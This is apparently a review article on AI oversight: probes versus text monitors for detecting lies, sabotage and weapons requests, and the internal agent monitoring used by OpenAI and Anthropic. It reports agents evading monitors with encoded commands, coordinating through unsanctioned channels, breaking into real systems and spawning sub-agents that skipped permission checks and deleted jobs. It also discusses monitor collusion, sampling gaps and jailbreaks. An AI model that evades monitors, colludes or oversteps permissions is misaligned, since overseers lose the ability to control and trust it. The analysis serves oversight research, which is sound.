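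The white-box entry used the same method but also questioned the watched model. It showed the model the conversation as something to audit, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and measured the model's preference for "no" over "yes". A linear probe contributed only when the conversation involved tools and the judge had found no factual claims to check, so the extra 0.019 of AUROC is weak evidence about probes. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winning white-box entry in the final round, held on ten new datasets, also relied on the watched model's judgement of its own transcript.

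The competition favored text methods more than many real settings would. Most of the lies seem to have been about general knowledge, which a judge can check from its own knowledge. EleutherAI also produced around 290 detectors in a month and used the leaderboard to guide its choices, while the baselines stayed fixed. Comparing the baseline judge with the baseline probe is fairer. Nearly all of the judge's lead over that probe came from Iris, and both were close to chance on Notus.

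Still, a trusted judge with 9 billion parameters did well against models with up to 120 billion. A developer may not need a probe or an untrusted monitor to detect lies about ordinary facts.

### Scores below chance

After the competition, EleutherAI tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. Each probe worked very well on some datasets but scored significantly below chance on at least one. With so many tests, some significant results will appear by luck, but other below-chance scores have been too large to dismiss as luck. On the denials of hazardous knowledge in Liars' Bench, the benchmark's own layer-20 probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, where chance is 0.5. The middle-layer probe, which had the same kind of training, ranked the same replies well.

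An inverted probe still carries information, since reversing its scores would turn 0.12 into 0.88. But the developer would need labelled lies from the new setting to know the scores were backwards, and the reversed probe would fail wherever the original worked.

Lower probe recall on unfamiliar data also raises the break-even value, which is the share of alarms the text monitor would have to withhold for the probe to catch as many bad actions. If the probe's recall fell from 43% to 20% in real use and the text monitor's stayed at 55%, the break-even value would rise from 22% to 64%. If the probe inverted and caught almost nothing, bad actions would go unreported even without collusion, and the text monitor would be better unless it withheld nearly every alarm.

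### Two properties that coincide in training

A probe's readings can invert when two properties that always occurred together in its training data separate in new data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. A developer wants to read the true bit from the model's activations to compare it with the model's answer.

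Suppose the developer trains the probe only on conversations with allies, where the model is expected to be honest. In these conversations, the true bit and the answer that the game requires are always the same. Write the true bit as t and the required answer as a, using +1 for a bit of 1 and −1 for a bit of 0. If the activations contain a signal for each, a simple probe computes

score = w_t·t + w_a·a

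With an ally, a = t, so the score is (w_t + w_a)t, which ranks these conversations perfectly whenever the weights have a positive sum. With a rival, a = −t, so the score is (w_t − w_a)t, which has the wrong sign whenever w_a is larger than w_t.

| Conversation | t | a | Score with w_t = 0.8, w_a = 0.2 | Score with w_t = 0.2, w_a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
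| Rival, bit is 1 | +1 | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

Both probes are perfect on allies, so testing on held-out ally conversations wouldn't reveal which one the developer had. On rivals, one has an AUROC of 1 and the other an AUROC of 0. Probe training usually includes a penalty on large weights, which favours whichever signal is stronger in the activations, and that may well be the wrong signal.

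Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals in every test conversation. At the final layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the model still represented the true bit. The probe trained on allies was also perfect on rivals at earlier layers, and its scores became inverted only later in the network, perhaps because the signal for the answer the model is about to give grows stronger near the output.

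Two probes can also disagree sharply without any further training of the watched model. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B various instructions to deceive rivals. For one version of the instructions, two probes both classified conversations with allies perfectly. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on that version's own ally conversations scored 0.080, while the probe trained with a different version scored 0.986.

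The game is very different from real monitoring. The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes trained on both kinds of conversation could still find it in several cases, but no model in those tests reliably deceived rivals. Jayabahu did not examine the failures other researchers had reported, so the game shows only that a reading below chance can have this cause.

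Something similar seems to affect lie detectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined probes trained on contrasting instructions, like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Each training example has two versions with the same statement but different instructions, and the probe reads only the words before it becomes clear whether the statement is true. The label therefore records whether the prompt told the model to be deceptive. In training, this works as well as a label for deception itself, but in real use a model can have a reason to deceive and still tell the truth.

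In one test, a prompt told Gemma 2 9B to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. A customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the dataset that contained such cases.

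Further training of the watched model can also make its activations unfamiliar to the probe, even when that training doesn't use the probe as a reward. Jayabahu cites experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues in which reinforcement learning of this kind left probes on four models with a mean AUROC of 0.376 outside their original domain. This result makes it harder to rely on FAR.AI's expectation that ordinary training will leave probes largely intact. Developers should at least retest a probe after each round of training.

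### Clues in the text

Another explanation is that probes rely on evidence anyone could read in the text. If a system prompt tells a model to do badly on a test, the activations will reflect that instruction, and a probe can score well by detecting those words. Researchers normally remove such passages before testing a text monitor, but haven't always done so for probes.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) measured how much probes depend on revealing text to detect three behaviours: deliberate underperformance, flattery and bias. Filtering out such text, including system prompts and written reasoning, lowered the AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The researchers also trained model organisms that never mentioned the behaviour. On these, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and the AUROC for underperformance was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

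Probes can fail on unfamiliar data because they rely on particular words or on formatting. *The Illusion of Intent* tested probes that seemed to detect malicious requests perfectly, but their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were removed. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmark questions.

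These findings weaken one of the main arguments for probes, that they can detect what a transcript doesn't show. A probe that relies on the system prompt adds little to a text monitor that can read the same prompt. It may still be worth having, because it takes little compute to run and has no goals that could lead it to ignore what it detects. But a developer who expects it to detect unstated intentions should test it on cases that contain no written sign of them. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did detect some hidden goals after the researchers removed the reasoning that revealed them.

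### Does broader training data help?

The obvious remedy is to train probes on examples in which deception doesn't coincide with a particular topic, wording or instruction. In Jayabahu's game, adding conversations with rivals was enough to fix the problem. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, also attributes the failures to narrow training data, and reports that training on more styles of text restored near-perfect detection in models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The broad FIBS dataset seems to have helped Hollinsworth and colleagues too, although they also changed the probe's design.

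Other attempts have gone less well. UK AISI retrained its probe on the more varied instructions Natarajan and colleagues had written, then tested it on models prompted to lie. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen3.6-27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen3.5-27B, so a developer could not have assumed the new data would help.

Natarajan and colleagues doubt that one probe can cover every kind of deception. They trained 2,000 probes and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the factual statements used explained only 2.5%. The best general-purpose probe raised the average AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.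 When they created lies of 16 known types, the probe designed for a type was among the three best in only half the cases.

Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 in nine of the ten cases. The activations therefore contain enough information to separate the two groups, but the probes may rely on clues specific to each dataset. So a high score on held-out examples from the same dataset is weak evidence that a probe will detect a new kind of lie.

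Language models trained to detect lies also generalize poorly. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied in a transcript. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types, barely better than prompting the model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help. Transfer depended on superficial similarities between lies. Training on cases where a model falsely denied being able to handle ASCII art helped with deliberately bad chess, which also involves pretended inability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Larger models with a simple prompt often did better than the specially trained ones. A capable text monitor may therefore cope better with unfamiliar lies than a probe or a fine-tuned model, if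 it is honest.

Extra data can also replace one shortcut with another. Al Zami and colleagues had built a detector from the difference between a model's activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. Its ranking was inverted on the denials of hazardous knowledge, and none of the deceptive characters had lied by claiming ignorance. The researchers added some that did, along with honest counterparts, and the ranking improved. But a detector built from the new characters alone flagged nearly every reply that said "I do not know", whether or not the reply was true. They then tested the expanded detector on 78 lies and 112 honest replies by Llama, all worded identically, and it did no better than random directions could.

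A narrower comparison worked better. It used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. Every question was followed by the same scripted denials, which were lies in the first group and honest in the second, so their wording could no longer distinguish the groups. The resulting detector separated the lies from the identical honest replies on two of four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. *The Illusion of Intent* also reports progress in a small pilot study that paired harmless and malicious requests with the same vocabulary.

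So whether the training data includes examples where the coincidence that misled the probe does not hold seems to matter more than how varied the data is. Developers can add such examples for coincidences they have thought of. For the rest, they need labelled examples of the behaviour itself, and Jayabahu points out that a developer may have none for a model that has never been caught deceiving anyone. Testing a probe on whole categories of deception that were left out of its training gives a more realistic estimate of its recall. No study here has shown that broader training data makes a probe reliable at detecting sabotage that a model chose for itself.

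## Monitors in use at AI companies

Google runs activation probes in Gemini, and Anthropic has built one into the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap, but they often fail on unfamiliar data.

### Why a probe costs so little

A probe reuses activations the monitored model has already computed, while a text monitor has to run the whole transcript, its instructions and any reasoning it writes through its own network.

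*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, compares the computation that linear probes and language models need. A linear probe that reads L layers with d activations each needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or 2Ld operations per token. For 46 layers of 4,096 activations, that is about 377,000 operations. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2N operations per token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many as the probe. A linear probe on a single layer needs only 8,192, nearly a million times fewer than the language model. McKenzie and colleagues also estimate that their probes need about a million times less computation than text monitors of similar accuracy.

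These figures exclude the resources needed to make the probe. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations, so a developer will probably need to train a new probe for each new model. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most customers of a commercial model don't have.

### An early controlled comparison

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes for high-stakes conversations on six datasets unlike the training data, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes matched fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on AUROC, but prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better. The break-even calculation used recall figures of 43% for the best probe and 55% for the best text monitor, which the researchers thought were too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. The probes caught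 far more high-stakes conversations at a much higher false-alarm rate, which a developer can accept when an alarm only triggers a second look.

Adding 32 examples from the intended setting to the training data also improved the probes, and with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

For a given computing budget, combining a probe with a text monitor worked better than using either alone. One fine-tuned text monitor with a billion parameters was less accurate than the probe, but the combination outperformed both, which suggests that the two monitors made different mistakes.

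The researchers' method of choosing cases for the text monitor would need to change in real use. Their cascade sent on the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and other conversations. If only one case in a thousand is bad, almost all the cases near the median are harmless, and a text monitor that read them would find very little. Google and Anthropic instead send on cases according to the score itself.

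### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens that contained an attack request before, after or among large amounts of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99% of these requests because so much code diluted the request's score.

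An attention probe is supposed to avoid this by learning which tokens matter. In its simplest form, it computes

score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation vector at token j after a small network has processed it, v gives the token's score, and q determines how much weight the score gets. If each of the request's 200 tokens gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 96% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but about 2% in a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe worked well on short prompts but missed 88% of the attacks in long ones.

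The researchers' solution was to replace averages with maxima. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of scoring weights, v_1, v_2 and so on, and adds up the highest score that each one gives to any token:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Extra code can no longer dilute the request, but each extra token adds a chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores high enough to set off the alarm, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at 1,000 tokens and a 59% chance at 900,000. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected uses a weighted version of the highest ten-token average.

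| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |

The overall error covers all the test sets, short and long, and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Training on long prompts worked slightly better than changing the design, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory.

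Google also used AlphaEvolve to search for probe designs automatically. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 attempts, it had found probes that also relied on maxima, one of which had an overall error of 2.53%.

### What the cascade gained

Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text monitor, had an overall error of 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe and 3.71% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On these figures, the probe was more accurate only than Flash-Lite, although parts of the paper describe probes as more accurate than the language models. The probe cost over 10,000 times less. All the figures have wide uncertainty.

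The probe and Flash also had different weaknesses. When the researchers applied known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request that get past a model's safeguards) to the attack requests, the probe missed 2% and Flash missed 9%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the requests as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either monitor alone. A cheaper version, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on every prompt, also had a lower error than Flash. Sending more than the best share to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe judged the clear cases better. However, the researchers chose the best share using the test results, and the error ranges of most versions overlapped, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving in cost.

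### Anthropic's safeguard against weapons requests

Cunningham and colleagues report figures from live traffic for a system meant to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version ran a fine-tuned language model over every exchange. The next was a cascade of two language models, in which the first was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second model on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the first stage. The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which takes almost no compute, and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. It therefore takes about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much as the cascade. It uses about a fortieth as much compute as the early version, which also used an older model.

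The probe has to judge an answer while Claude is still writing it, which complicates the training. The label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin just like a harmless one. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that shared beginning a low score whenever something harmful followed. Cunningham and colleagues first average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives z_t at token t. They then weight the penalty at each token by

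w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_j)

A point with an average score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4, so the harmless beginning of an exchange hardly counts. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a heavy weight, as it should, because a single alarm would cut off the answer. Both changes improved the probe, as did reading every layer instead of a few.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines their scores before the sigmoid:

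final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × text classifier

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic from December 2025 to January 2026 and found that it would refuse 0.05% of requests. An earlier paper had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation of these safeguards, but in the new paper's comparison the rate was 0.073% for the previous generation and 0.036% for the cascade of two language models. The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but did not bring its refusal rate below the cascade's.

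Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts trying to break the final system. They found no attack that worked on all eight dangerous test questions, and one that got detailed answers to most of them. Against the cascade of two language models, testers had found five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or none almost half the time. The final system seems to be about as hard to break as the more expensive cascade, but the test was too small to show that it is harder.

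On recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier. The two ranked the attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, although all three had similar training data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is some of the best evidence that a probe and a text monitor share fewer errors than two text monitors do. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, so questions from chemists and biologists may make up a disproportionate share of the cases sent to the second stage.

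### Misuse is an easier problem

Both companies use their monitors to detect users who want something dangerous. A language model has no obvious reason to protect a stranger who asks for help making a weapon, so the results estimate how well honest monitors work and provide no evidence about whether a monitor would collude with the model it watches. The same arrangement would be riskier if Anthropic used it to detect sabotage by Claude, because Haiku is closely related to the watched model and a low enough score from Haiku could cancel the probe's alarm.

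The source of the training labels would also matter more for detecting sabotage than for detecting misuse. In their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on labels from a classifier fine-tuned from the same model. This is convenient for detecting misuse, but a classifier derived from the monitored model could deliberately mislabel examples of sabotage. Labels from their synthetic data worked about equally well, so a developer could probably avoid this risk.

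Companies also have more examples of misuse to learn from. Google's security experts can write attack requests, and Anthropic's testers made hundreds of thousands of attempts to get past its safeguards. No company has a comparable collection of sabotage that a model carried out without being told to. The accuracy of these probes on live products therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well they would detect a misaligned agent, though their running cost should still be low.

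### Who reads the agents' transcripts?

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents mainly with text monitors from the same model families as the agents. OpenAI announced in 2026 that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models. The monitor reads the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, and people review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor has found agents that encoded commands to get past monitors or called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI had not detected any real sabotage or scheming.

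Readers asked whether a scheming model would report itself. A member of the OpenAI team agreed that this was a concern and said the company needed to watch for collusion. He thought using the strongest models still made sense for now, because most misbehaviour came from agents too eager to finish a task. He added that several monitors, including older models, check each transcript. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another through an unsanctioned channel.

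Anthropic also uses models related to the ones being monitored, but its monitors read much less of some traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists what each monitor reads.

| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent set-ups | Claude Opus 4.6, sees output only | All |
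| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6, sees output only | 5% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | Claude Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Claude Opus 4.8, sees prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

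Sampling, like collusion, lowers a monitor's recall. A text monitor that would catch 55% of bad actions catches only about 14% if it reads a random quarter of them. A probe with 43% recall that ran on everything would catch about three times as many, even if the text monitor were honest. Anthropic does better than this in common agent set-ups, where Opus 4.6 reads all the output with extended reasoning. A probe with a 1% false-positive rate would also raise 10,000 false alarms on a million harmless transcripts, while researchers read 50 cases a week. A language model would probably have to choose those 50, which would give a colluding monitor another chance to help the model it monitors.

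According to Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic responds to worries about coverage by arguing that a model disposed to do serious harm would have to plan or attempt it often enough for monitors to catch it at least once. The strength of this argument depends on the share of actions a monitor reads. If it reads a random 25%, it has a better than 95% chance of reading at least one of 11 attempts. At 0.2%, the same chance requires about 1,500 attempts. In either case, the monitor must also recognise the attempt as harmful and report it.

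Thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, and points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations. In three incidents the models broke into real systems, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. Collusion isn't needed to explain these failures, because a monitor can't flag problems in transcripts it never receives.

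Another incident involved agents that were not monitored. According to ai.rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this.

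By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It had also added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person. Anthropic does not say whether this classifier is a probe or a language model. A similar classifier now runs during reinforcement learning, with changes meant to avoid teaching models to evade it. Using probes as training rewards carries the same risk.

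Anthropic found that human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use for longer. More accurate monitors would not fix this on their own, but reviewers might dismiss fewer real warnings if they saw fewer false ones.

A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the company's own testers had attacked only one key component of the system.

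In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Claude models was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also describes the review as accepting the report's conclusion but questioning its methods. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR judged the monitoring to be weaker than the published evidence suggested.
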